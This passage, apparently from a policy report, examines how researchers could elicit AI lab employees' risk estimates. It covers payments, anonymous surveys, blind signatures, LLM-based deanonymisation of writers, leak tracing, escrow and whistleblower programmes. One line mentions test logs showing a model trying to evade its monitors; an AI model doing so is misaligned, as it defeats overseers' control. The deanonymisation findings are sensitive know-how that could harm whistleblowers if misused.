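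Payments therefore can't replace protection. If employees are confident that nobody can trace their answers, a payment only has to outweigh the effort of thinking or a mild sense of loyalty, and $22.50 might be enough for some. A payment is much less likely to change a motivated belief. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is 3% thinks 3% is the most profitable answer, and the bonuses in the bargaining experiments didn't stop students from favouring their own side.

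Payment records can also reveal people's answers. If the incident in the researcher's question doesn't happen and the accounts show that an employee received $960, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the employee answered 20%. Truth serum has a similar weakness, because everyone who gives the same answer gets the same score for it. The points for predictions partly hide that score, but a large gap between two groups of payments would still suggest that the groups gave different answers.

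Donating to charity, as Prelec's team did, avoids paying people by name, though some will care less about money for a charity than money for themselves. The researcher could also hold a raffle, giving each respondent up to a 10% chance of winning $10,000 instead of a payment of up to $1,000. If no incident happened, someone who answered 20% would have a 9.6% chance of winning, and someone who answered 5% would have a 9.98% chance. The accounts would show who had won, but winning would reveal almost nothing about the person's answer.

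### Coordinated answers and insider trading

Staff could coordinate to increase their winnings. In the truth serum example, suppose 40 unworried employees secretly agree to answer "yes". The share of "yes" answers rises from 30% to 40%, twice the predicted 20%, and each of the 40 earns log(2), or 0.69, instead of the −0.13 they would have earned by honestly answering "no". The survey would also overstate how worried staff are. Under reciprocal scoring, two friends in different groups could agree on a number. Karger and colleagues recommend hiding who is in which group, but that would be hard in a company where colleagues talk every day.

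The Brier score is safer in this respect because employees can't coordinate to change an outcome unrelated to them. But they can influence some outcomes at their own lab. Someone who gave an incident a 90% chance gains if one happens, so they might classify a borderline case as serious. Someone outside the lab should therefore decide what counts as an incident, and nobody who handles incidents should stand to win a large prize from the result.

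Markets inside a listed company also create a legal problem. If a price showed that staff expected a lab's main product to fail a safety test, that price could be inside information. The company might then have to stop employees who had seen the price from trading its shares, or disclose the problem early. Google decided against markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

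An employee who bets on a public prediction market takes a personal risk, because trading on an employer's secrets could break both a confidentiality agreement and the law. Such markets have offered contracts on companies' earnings since September 2025. A survey that pays modest prizes for private answers and publishes only totals, after a delay, would avoid most of these problems. The researcher would still need legal advice before asking about anything that could move a company's share price.

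### Near-term questions as a test of calibration

Researchers can't yet score estimates of catastrophe, but they can find out who is good at estimating more ordinary risks. They might ask employees for the chance that the lab will report a serious incident within a year, or that outside testers will break a new safeguard within a week of its release. They could then check how well calibrated each employee is.

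This takes many questions. Suppose the events happen 10% of the time, and one employee always answers 10% while another always answers 20%. The first employee's Brier score will be better by an average of only 0.01 per question, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.06. The researcher would need about 140 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. A lab could probably write 140 questions in a year, but many would depend on the same few model releases and so wouldn't be independent.

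The researcher must also link each person's answers over time, which makes it harder to keep respondents anonymous. A pseudonym would help, but a respondent who was unusually accurate about one team's projects might still be easy to identify.

With enough results, the researcher could report the catastrophe estimates of the best forecasters separately. If their median were 15% and everyone else's were 4%, a regulator would have some reason, though a fairly weak one, to take the higher figure more seriously. Someone who is good at predicting incidents with familiar causes may not be good at predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

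Small probabilities are especially hard to check. If an employee gives 300 events a 0.1% chance each and none of them happens, that record is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, nearly ten times the employee's estimate. Good scores can also come from better access rather than better judgment. A security engineer who reads the incident logs every morning should beat most colleagues on questions about next month's incidents, but the logs contain little information about the chance of a catastrophe by 2050.

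## Anonymous surveys, tip lines and escrow

The usual way to ask employees something sensitive is an anonymous form, but an answer can still be traced to its sender through the employee's laptop, the company's network logs, the survey's own records or the wording of a comment.

### The AIWI survey

AIWI's 2026 survey is open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The survey covers concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how labs evaluate concerns and which channels people use. The listed topics don't include the probability of a catastrophe, so the results will probably reveal more about why insiders keep quiet than about how worried they are. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

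AIWI runs the form on LimeSurvey, a survey platform, and Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects people, but responses that omit the employer can't show whether labs differ. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies anyway, which gives loyal employees one less reason to make their own lab look good.

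To keep out impostors, AIWI controls how it recruits people, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. It also says "We monitor metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises "no metadata collection". These statements could both be true if the promise refers to data that identifies a device, such as an IP address, and the monitoring only covers data such as how long people spend on each page. An engineer with $840,000 in unvested equity shouldn't have to guess what AIWI collects, and AIWI could settle this by listing every field it stores.

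### From the laptop to the survey's records

Encryption hides an employee's answers from the company network, but the network can usually log which site the employee visited and when. On a work laptop, monitoring software may record the screen. AIWI therefore advises people to use a personal device and a private network, and provides a code they can scan to switch to their phone.

Timing can identify respondents even if the survey never stores an IP address. If the company's log shows that one employee was on the survey site from 14:05 to 14:11, and the survey recorded a response at 14:11, anyone who obtains both records can match them. The collector can prevent this by storing only the week each response arrived.

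The recruitment link can also compromise anonymity. A personal link for each employee lets the collector see who gave which answer. A shared link is safer, but if an organiser posts it in a private chat with 12 members, every response through it probably came from one of them. AIWI's controlled recruitment could create small groups like this.

AIWI also offers interviews and suggests that people book them under an email alias. Its suggestions include Apple's Hide My Email, which creates an unrelated random address, and adding "+survey" to a Gmail username, which is much less private because the username stays visible.

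### Proving employment without giving a name

A survey that anybody can fill in may produce a plausible result by accident. In the first example, 48 of the lab's 216 respondents (22%) said they were worried. If 30 outsiders also filled in the form and all claimed to be worried, the result would be 78 out of 246, or 32%. That is close to the true 30%, but only because the outsiders happened to offset the low response rate among worried staff.

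The simplest check that preserves anonymity is to hand out survey codes on paper. The organisers put 400 single-use codes in sealed envelopes, and each employee takes one from a box, so nobody knows who has which code. This requires the lab's cooperation and a box that everyone can reach.

A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s, does the same online. The employee's computer picks a random number *m*, which will become the token, and a second random number *r* to disguise it. The verifier has a public key, made up of the numbers *N* and *e*, and a private key *d* that reverses the effect of *e*. The employee proves to the verifier that they work at the lab, perhaps by showing a staff badge, and sends the disguised token *m r*<sup>*e*</sup>. The verifier signs it with the private key:

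$$(m\,r^e)^d = m^d\,r \pmod N$$

The employee divides by *r*, which leaves *m*<sup>*d*</sup>, a valid signature on a token that the verifier has never seen. Later, the employee submits *m* and *m*<sup>*d*</sup> with their answers. The survey checks the signature with the public key and rejects any token that has already been used. Even if the verifier and the survey's operator compare records, they have no mathematical way to match a token to a person.

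Responses might still be matched to employees in other ways. If someone collects a token at 9:00 and a response arrives at 9:04, the timing links the two, so people should wait a few days between collecting a token and responding. A dishonest verifier could sign one employee's token with a special key and recognise it later, so everyone has to be able to confirm that they got the same public key. The verifier also knows who asked for a token. If only 20 of the 400 staff collect one, each response comes from one of those 20, and collecting a token may itself look suspicious. It would be better for everyone to collect one, including people who don't plan to answer.

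Organisers of open letters usually use a simpler method. An anonymous signer proves their employment to the organisers, for example by writing from a work address, and the published list shows only the employer. The signer's name is kept confidential, but the organisers know it. *Pacing the Frontier* had 267 anonymous signers on its first day. If its organisers checked them this way, for a while they held a list of names that someone could have stolen or a court could have demanded. A message from a work address also passes through the employer's mail server.

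### Narrowing 400 people to one

A survey response can identify someone even if they don't give their name. Suppose the example lab has 20 teams of 20 people, and a survey asks for team, seniority and nationality. Knowing the respondent's team narrows 400 people to 20. If there are four equally common levels of seniority, knowing the level leaves five people. If a fifth of the staff share the respondent's nationality, typically only one of those five does.

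Survey collectors commonly protect respondents by withholding results for any group with fewer than, say, 10 respondents. Readers might then see results for whole teams but not for the senior members of one team. This protection can fail if the collector publishes results for overlapping groups. Suppose one table shows that 4 of a team's 11 respondents are worried, and another shows that 3 of the 10 who aren't managers are worried. Both groups are large enough to publish, but subtracting one result from the other reveals that the manager is worried. Repeated surveys allow the same subtraction when somebody leaves the team. A minimum group size also gives no protection if all 11 respondents say they are worried.

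The minimum group size applies only to what the collector publishes, and the raw file still contains a row for each person. It is safer not to ask for nationality and to offer only two levels of seniority. But these protections also hide information. If the six people who test the most dangerous abilities of new models were far more worried than everyone else, a survey with a minimum group size of 10 would not show it.

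### What a comment reveals

A comment's writing style can reveal who wrote it, a risk that a bare number doesn't carry. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether AI models could name the writer of a single text without a list of candidates or access to the web. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. Someone trying to find out who wrote a critical comment could therefore act only on the model's more confident guesses.

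People who have written a lot in public are most at risk of being identified. Fable 5.2 identified none of the conference reviewers it reported as unfamiliar and 76% of those most familiar to it. In a separate set of private reviews by six researchers, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23% of those by the other four. Senior safety researchers, whose risk estimates would carry the most weight, are probably the easiest to identify. Short texts are harder to attribute, but Fable 5.2 found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

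An employer would have an easier task than these models did, because it has a staff list and years of everyone's messages. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a list helps. The researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and other direct identifiers. With 1,000 candidate accounts, their system found 68% of the matches, and nine in ten of its guesses were right. With 89,000 candidates, it found 55%. These people had once linked their two profiles openly, so they may have been less careful than a frightened employee.

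In a more realistic test, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web access partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, using those of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent apparently identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly. The researchers estimated that it cost $1 to $4 per profile, so running it on all 216 of the example lab's respondents would cost less than $900.

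Employees can ask an AI model to rewrite a comment before they submit it. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, rewriting cut the identification rate for private reviews from about 41% to 15%, but it helped much less with stories and papers, where the content reveals more about the author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more targeted method, in which an AI agent first explains what points to the author and then uses that explanation to guide the rewriting. The most convenient chatbot for lab staff may belong to their employer, so a model running on their own computer would be safer.

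AI can also identify the wrong person. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. For 45% of the users it knew well and could already recognise, it then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person. A malicious employee could use such imitations to frame a colleague. The risk of misidentification also gives an accused employee a reasonable defence, though that may not help someone employed at will.

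The collector can avoid most of these problems by asking only for numbers and tick-box answers, or by summarising comments instead of quoting them, but readers then learn less about why staff are worried.

### How companies look for leakers

Even when an employee's words have been perfectly reworded, the facts in them can identify the employee if only a few people knew those facts. OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks this way, and the same tool would work just as well on a quotation from a staff survey. The report comes from one person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

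A company can also mark its documents before they leak. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once traced a leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email, but with a different pattern of single and double spaces between the sentences in each copy. Nine gaps allow 512 patterns, enough to give each of the example lab's 400 staff a unique copy. An employee who pastes a passage into a comment could copy the pattern with it.

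Companies act on what they find. Meta dismissed about 20 employees for leaking, The Verge reported in February 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had come under suspicion over conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected them of giving model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. OpenAI was also on alert because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) adds that the three had been fighting to let outsiders examine AI systems. Signal protects messages as they travel between phones, but anyone who gets hold of one of the phones can read or photograph the conversation.

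### Where to send a fuller report

An employee who wants to explain an estimate, or to report the facts behind it, needs something better than a comment box.

| Channel | Who could learn the reporter's name | How the recipient can ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | The employer or its contractor | Directly, or through an anonymous inbox if there is one |
| EU AI Office's tool | Officials, if the reporter gives it | Through an anonymous inbox |
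| Encrypted drop box | Nobody, if the reporter makes no mistakes | When the reporter logs in again |
| Journalist | The journalist and often an editor | Directly |
| Lawyer or legal-aid group | The lawyer | Directly |

An internal hotline reaches the people who can fix a problem fastest, and employees often start there. *Call on AI companies* notes that three-quarters of those who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. But employees have to trust the people who handle their reports. Before Anthropic had published its own policy, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company against the complaint.

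Outsiders can't always examine these arrangements. In answers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs were not public. *A Right to Warn* had asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Blind-signed tokens could provide one, because the board would know that a report came from an employee without knowing which one.

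The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that it is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. Officials can then send questions through a secure inbox, and the reporter can answer anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

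The tool is a good model for reporting facts but less useful for estimates, because it is for suspected breaches of the Act. People making a report also need to choose the right form, because the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires them to identify themselves and give contact details.

With an encrypted drop box, sources rely less on the recipient's promises. SecureDrop, which many newspapers use, works through Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. It gives each source a random codename, which they can use to return and read journalists' questions. AIWI also offers a form that people reach through Tor. But a drop box can't protect a source who visits it from a work laptop or uploads a document with a hidden mark, and a source who loses the codename can't continue the conversation.

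Journalists can make a concern public and check it with other sources, but they decide what to print, and US federal law gives them no general right to protect a source's name in court. A lawyer has a stronger duty of secrecy and can tell an employee, before they disclose anything, which disclosures the law protects. Legal-aid groups for whistleblowers offer this advice free or at low cost. Groups in this field can come under pressure, so an employee has reason to ask what information a group stores as well as what it promises. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of the companies sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

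### Escrow

All these channels require somebody to go first. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic (2012) proposed a remedy in *Information Escrows*. A person gives a sealed report to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only under conditions agreed in advance. In their main example, the intermediary passes a report of sexual harassment to the authorities only if another person accuses the same individual, so neither accuser has to come forward alone. The two reports are also more credible together, because each person wrote theirs before learning of the other's.

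Callisto, a US nonprofit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault and introduced it at universities in 2015. A user stores an encrypted record with something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or a social media profile. The record stays sealed unless it matches another record that identifies the same person. In the original version, the university received the reports after a match. In a later design, a legal adviser contacts each survivor separately to discuss what to do.

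Callisto's cryptographic design, which Anjana Rajan and colleagues published in 2018, prevents even Callisto from opening a record until a second user names the same attacker. That person's identifier determines a secret straight line, *y* = *ax* + *k*, where *k* unlocks the records. Each user's record contains one point on the line. One point is consistent with every possible *k*, but two points determine the line and reveal *k*. A separate server helps to compute the line, so an outsider can't find it by trying a list of likely names.

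Automatic matching works for survivors because two of them can enter the same phone number. Two lab employees may describe the same worrying test in different words, and software can't match their reports without reading them. Psst.org, a nonprofit for whistleblowers in technology and government, has lawyers look for connections. Employees put what they know into an encrypted "digital safe" and can allow the lawyers to compare it with other deposits. The lawyers can then combine several people's information and take it to a regulator or journalist without naming anyone. Information that matches nothing can stay in the safe. People are better than software at noticing that two reports concern the same event, but depositors have to trust the lawyers who read their information.

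Whether escrow produces more reports depends on how many people know about the problem. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it directly and a 20% chance of depositing a report in an escrow that opens after two reports. If 20 people know, the chance that anyone reports directly is 64%, and the chance that the escrow opens is 93%. If only three people know, the figures are 14% and 10%, so escrow does slightly worse, and there is also a 38% chance that exactly one report stays sealed while the danger continues. A depositor could reduce this risk by asking the escrow to show the report to a lawyer after six months without a match.

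Escrow is better suited to risk estimates, because so many people can hold the same one. Employees could each deposit a signed statement that they put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%, and say how many colleagues would have to join before the escrow published their name. Suppose that among the example lab's 120 worried staff, 20 want at least 10 names on the list, another 30 want at least 40, and another 40 want at least 80. Nobody in these groups would be the first to sign an open letter, but the escrow would publish all 90 names together because everyone's condition is met. This result is fragile, because if 11 members of the last group stayed away, only 79 people would remain and the escrow would publish just 50 names.

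A manager could also deposit a false statement to find out who else had signed or to push the total over a threshold. Employment checks make this harder for outsiders but don't stop a manager who works at the lab. The escrow should therefore keep the running total secret and let depositors withdraw at any time before publication.

### Judging an unsigned report

Names affect how seriously people take a warning. AIWI has collected six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. The successes it highlights appear to come from the named cases. They include safety reports that contributed to the recall of two million vehicles, and testimony that shaped European and British law. That pattern may be partly because the effects of anonymous reports are harder to trace. But a named witness can also appear before a committee, and listeners can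 look up what the witness worked on.

Anonymity hurts a report's credibility less when the report contains facts that someone else can check. A single anonymous estimate of 40% is nearly useless, because it could come from a researcher who has spent a year testing the model, a new recruit or a prankster. Individual identities matter less in a survey, where readers mainly need to know that the respondents work at the lab, that nobody answered twice and how many people didn't respond.

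An intermediary can restore some of the lost information by vouching for a source. A lawyer or journalist might check an employee's identity and then describe them as "a researcher who has seen the results". Each added detail makes the estimate more credible but also makes the employee easier to identify. At the example lab, "a member of the safety staff" describes 400 people, while "a senior member of the testing team" might describe five.

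Follow-up questions, like those Anthropic put to five of its staff about Opus 4.6, involve the same trade-off. Collectors can't ask them through an ordinary anonymous form, but with an anonymous inbox like the EU AI Office's, they could ask everyone whether they meant extinction or any large disaster, and whether they were assuming that safeguards would improve. Those questions are fairly safe because hundreds of people could give the same answers. Answers to "What changed your mind?" would be more informative but much more likely to identify the respondent.

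## Whistleblowing in finance, medicine and government

Employees reported false accounting, dangerous drugs and secret surveillance programmes long before frontier AI labs existed. Their cases are the best evidence available on what happens to insiders who speak up and whether protection or money persuades more of them to do so.

### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. Beri and Baker picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries, and 43% involved government bodies. Many of the results are ranges because published accounts left some facts unclear.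 For example, between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report to an outsider | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 83% |

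Money was a motive in 27% of the cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. At least a third also seem to have held a grudge. Many had hesitated because they feared retaliation or social pressure, or doubted that anyone would act on their report.

Several of these figures are distorted because they come from famous cases. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and that journalists cover 10% of those cases but only 2% of the others, because a sacked employee makes a better story. Then 20 of the 36 famous cases, or 56%, involve retaliation, although the true rate is 20%. Nobody knows how much more coverage retaliation cases get, so the true rate could be well below 57%.

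By contrast, the 13% figure for anonymity is probably far too low for whistleblowers in general, because reporters prefer a named hero. Two of the four people who sought anonymity lost it. Investigators identified Chelsea Manning, who gave US military files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who sent a secret intelligence report to a news site, and both went to prison. The lists also tend to miss employees who reported a problem internally and got it fixed, so the true share of first reports that go to outsiders is probably below 50%.

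Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only people whose tips had succeeded. The 87% figure therefore doesn't show that moral conviction makes people speak up, because colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same convictions and more to lose.

### Who exposed corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, avoided part of this problem by starting from frauds instead of whistleblowers. They collected shareholder lawsuits against large US companies from 1996 to 2004, removed those that looked frivolous, and read roughly 800 news articles on each of the remaining 216 cases to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

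Among employees who gave their names, 82% (apparently 14 of 17) said their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their responsibilities. It is hard to tell how much of this was punishment, because a company caught in a large fraud may lay people off anyway. Dyck and colleagues had a comparison group for auditors. Half of the auditing firms that exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% of those that audited a fraudulent company without exposing it.

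Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the US government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated it. If the suit succeeds, that person can keep 15–30% of what the government recovers. Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

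The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries. But it is based on only about 20 health care cases, judging by their percentages. False bills may also simply be easier for employees to recognise than false accounts.

A study with data through 2004 found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, but with so little data from after the Act, it could easily have missed a modest one. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review from April 2026, cites evidence that people report less when they expect retaliation to harm them more, and that stronger protections or incentives increase reporting.

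### What pharmaceutical whistleblowers went through

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 False Claims Act cases that drug companies had settled, and interviewed 26 of them. All 26 had received money, a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, and all said the prospect of a reward had not motivated them.

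People who have received millions have an obvious reason to say that, but it fits how they behaved. Only six had set out to bring such a suit. The others filed one after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them. Of the 22 who worked for the company they accused, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally.

For comparison, $3 million is about five years of the pre-tax pay that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers. But these whistleblowers waited an average of 4.9 years from filing to the end of the case. Eighteen of the 22 insiders said the company had pressured them, at least eight described devastating financial losses, and only two still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after the settlement. Most felt that the payout had not been worth what they went through, although 22 of the 26 still thought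 they had done something important. The four outsiders reported no comparable problems.

Most of the insiders were also new to their positions. Ten noticed the problem after joining the company and six after a promotion. A researcher who wants to know what a lab's staff have come to see as normal might therefore start with recent arrivals.

### How the SEC pays for tips

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower has to go to court. The SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, requires only a tip.

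1. An employee sends the SEC information about a possible violation of securities law. The information has to come from the employee's own knowledge or analysis, and the employee has to send it before the SEC asks for it.
2. An employee who wants to stay anonymous files through a lawyer, who passes on the SEC's questions. The employee has to reveal their name to the SEC before collecting any money.
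3. The SEC investigates. Only an action that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions can produce an award.
4. The employee applies for an award and, if successful, receives 10–30% of the money the SEC collects.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials set each whistleblower's award percentage. They can raise it for people who supplied important information, gave a lot of help or first used the company's own reporting system. They can lower it for people who waited too long or took part in the misconduct, and in fiscal 2025 they reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. They normally pay the maximum of 30% if that would probably come to $5 million or less and nothing counts against the whistleblower.

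In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The year before, it awarded about $60 million to 48 people. In fiscal 2024 it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, including about $98 million to two of them, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. One year's total is therefore a poor guide to the next. Awards may shrink in the next few years because they depend on sanctions. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and that the money it obtained from them fell to about $1.1 billion.

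The average award in 2026 was about $2.4 million. The engineer in the earlier example had $840,000 in unvested equity. If reporting carried a 20% chance of dismissal, the low end of Beri and Baker's range, the expected loss would be $168,000. A 7% chance of an average award would cover it. An employee with documents that prove a large fraud might reasonably hope for better odds, but most people who send the SEC a tip have far worse odds.

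### Whether rewards attract weak claims

A common objection is that rewards encourage worthless accusations. The SEC does receive many tips that lead nowhere. In fiscal 2025 it received about 27,000 tips in total, about 12,000 of them from two people. The other 15,000 amount to more than 300 for each person who received an award that year, although many of those awards were for tips from earlier years.

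Sorting the tips is manageable, though. If an official spent half an hour on each of the 15,000, the work would take 7,500 hours a year, or about four full-time staff. The SEC also pays nothing for weak tips, and it can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award. It barred five people in fiscal 2025.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often those tips lead to fines. A company that expects to be fined whether or not it obeys the law has little reason to obey it. An AI whistleblower office therefore needs investigators who understand the technology well enough to reject a convincing but mistaken report.

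The best test of the objection is whether larger rewards lead to weaker claims. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied US appeals court rulings that strengthened the financial incentives under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country but not others. Where incentives grew, whistleblowers filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. Both shares should have fallen if the extra suits had mostly been weak. Dyck and colleagues similarly concluded that rewards in health care did not seem to produce an excessive number of frivolous suits.

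Money could also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which concluded that paying people makes them more likely to report wrongdoing but found conflicting evidence on whether rewards weaken those moral reasons. The court rulings suggest that rewards bring in more whistleblowers than they drive away.

Whistleblowing also seems to change how companies behave later. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations to the US government with similar companies without such allegations. In the following years, the accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax. Closer attention from auditors and regulators may explain some of the change,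 but the public benefits either way. However, safety tests are harder to check than accounts, so a lab might find it easier to resume its earlier behavior.

### Internal reports as a healthy sign

Most pharmaceutical insiders complained to their own company first, so how companies handle such complaints is important. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies.

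They found the opposite, as they explained in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of an earlier version. Companies whose use of the internal system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavy use of the system was not associated with more reports to regulators.

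These are only associations. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, so good management may explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. But the result is a good reason not to treat silence as reassuring. If one lab reports that its staff raised four safety concerns last year and another reports 40, the first may have fewer problems, or its employees may not think anyone would listen.

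### Warnings about danger in medicine

Fraud cases are an imperfect guide to AI labs because they are mainly about whether somebody broke a rule. Medicine also has cases of people who got into trouble for warning that a product was dangerous. *Why PLoS Sponsored a Roundtable of Medical Whistleblowers* (2005) describes a private meeting of several of them, including David Graham, a senior drug-safety official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whose research pointed to serious heart risks from the painkiller Vioxx.

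*Caveat Medicus* examined 14 clinicians who had published reports of serious or fatal reactions to cancer-related drugs and devices. The manufacturers mostly responded negatively. Other academics were generally supportive or neutral, but FDA staff were supportive in only two cases. Many of the warnings still led to changes in product labels, and four were associated with settlements of more than $900 million.

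Graham and the clinicians had patient data that other scientists could examine. The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be test logs that show how often a model tried to evade its monitors.

### What a lab employee could file

Under the SEC's programme, an employee who has only a 20% risk estimate has nothing to file. The estimate is not an allegation of a violation, so it cannot lead to a sanction or an award, and raising the award from 30% to 50% would make no difference.

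Reward programmes can still reveal other people's risk estimates. Suppose the example lab sells shares and writes in the offering documents that its safety team considers the risk from its next model "very low". An employee has the team's internal memo, which puts the risk at 8%, and an email from a manager asking the team to remove the number. An investigator can check the documents, as with a false public statement under SB 53, so the employee's own estimate hardly matters.

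Calling a risk "very low" can mislead investors even if it is only an opinion. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in such documents can be misleading if the company doesn't sincerely hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. Whistleblowers can also be paid for exposing misleading statements. In fiscal 2025, the SEC awarded more than $4.5 million to a group who had revealed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project.

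A whistleblower would do better to send a record of the whole team's views, such as the full results of a staff survey or the minutes of the meeting that approved the model, than one worried colleague's memo. The memo would be much weaker evidence, since the lab could truthfully say that most of the team disagreed. Earlier drafts of a risk report would also help if they showed that the risk estimate changed from "moderate" to "very low" without any new test results.

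Employees who can't safely copy documents can still tell investigators where to look. One SEC whistleblower in fiscal 2025 saved officials a lot of time by identifying key witnesses and documents and helping staff prepare subpoenas. The whistleblower received no payment, because the SEC had not collected any money when it decided on the award. An employee at an AI lab could similarly name a test that was cut short and the people who ran it.

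AI safety laws would need much larger penalties to support similar rewards. California's SB 53 pays whistleblowers nothing and caps developers' penalties at $1 million per violation. Even a reward of 30% of that maximum would be only $300,000, far less than the $840,000 in equity the engineer has at stake. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless the sanctions are large enough. But the reward has to stay below the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine and share the profit. Covering the engineer's equity would take 84% of a $1 million penalty.

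Rewards also arrive slowly. If an AI case took as long as the pharmaceutical ones, an employee who filed today wouldn't be paid until late 2031, when the model in question would be long obsolete. An AI whistleblower office could instead pay a modest fixed sum as soon as it confirmed that a document was genuine and important. Labs would object that this pays staff to hand over trade secrets, so the office would have to pay only for evidence about safety and keep the documents confidential. Because the payment wouldn't depend on a sanction, it could also reward evidence of a danger that breaks no law.

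## Confidential safety reports and engineers' estimates in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

The best-known case of an outsider getting risk estimates from insiders comes from the inquiry into the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

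### Feynman's slips of paper

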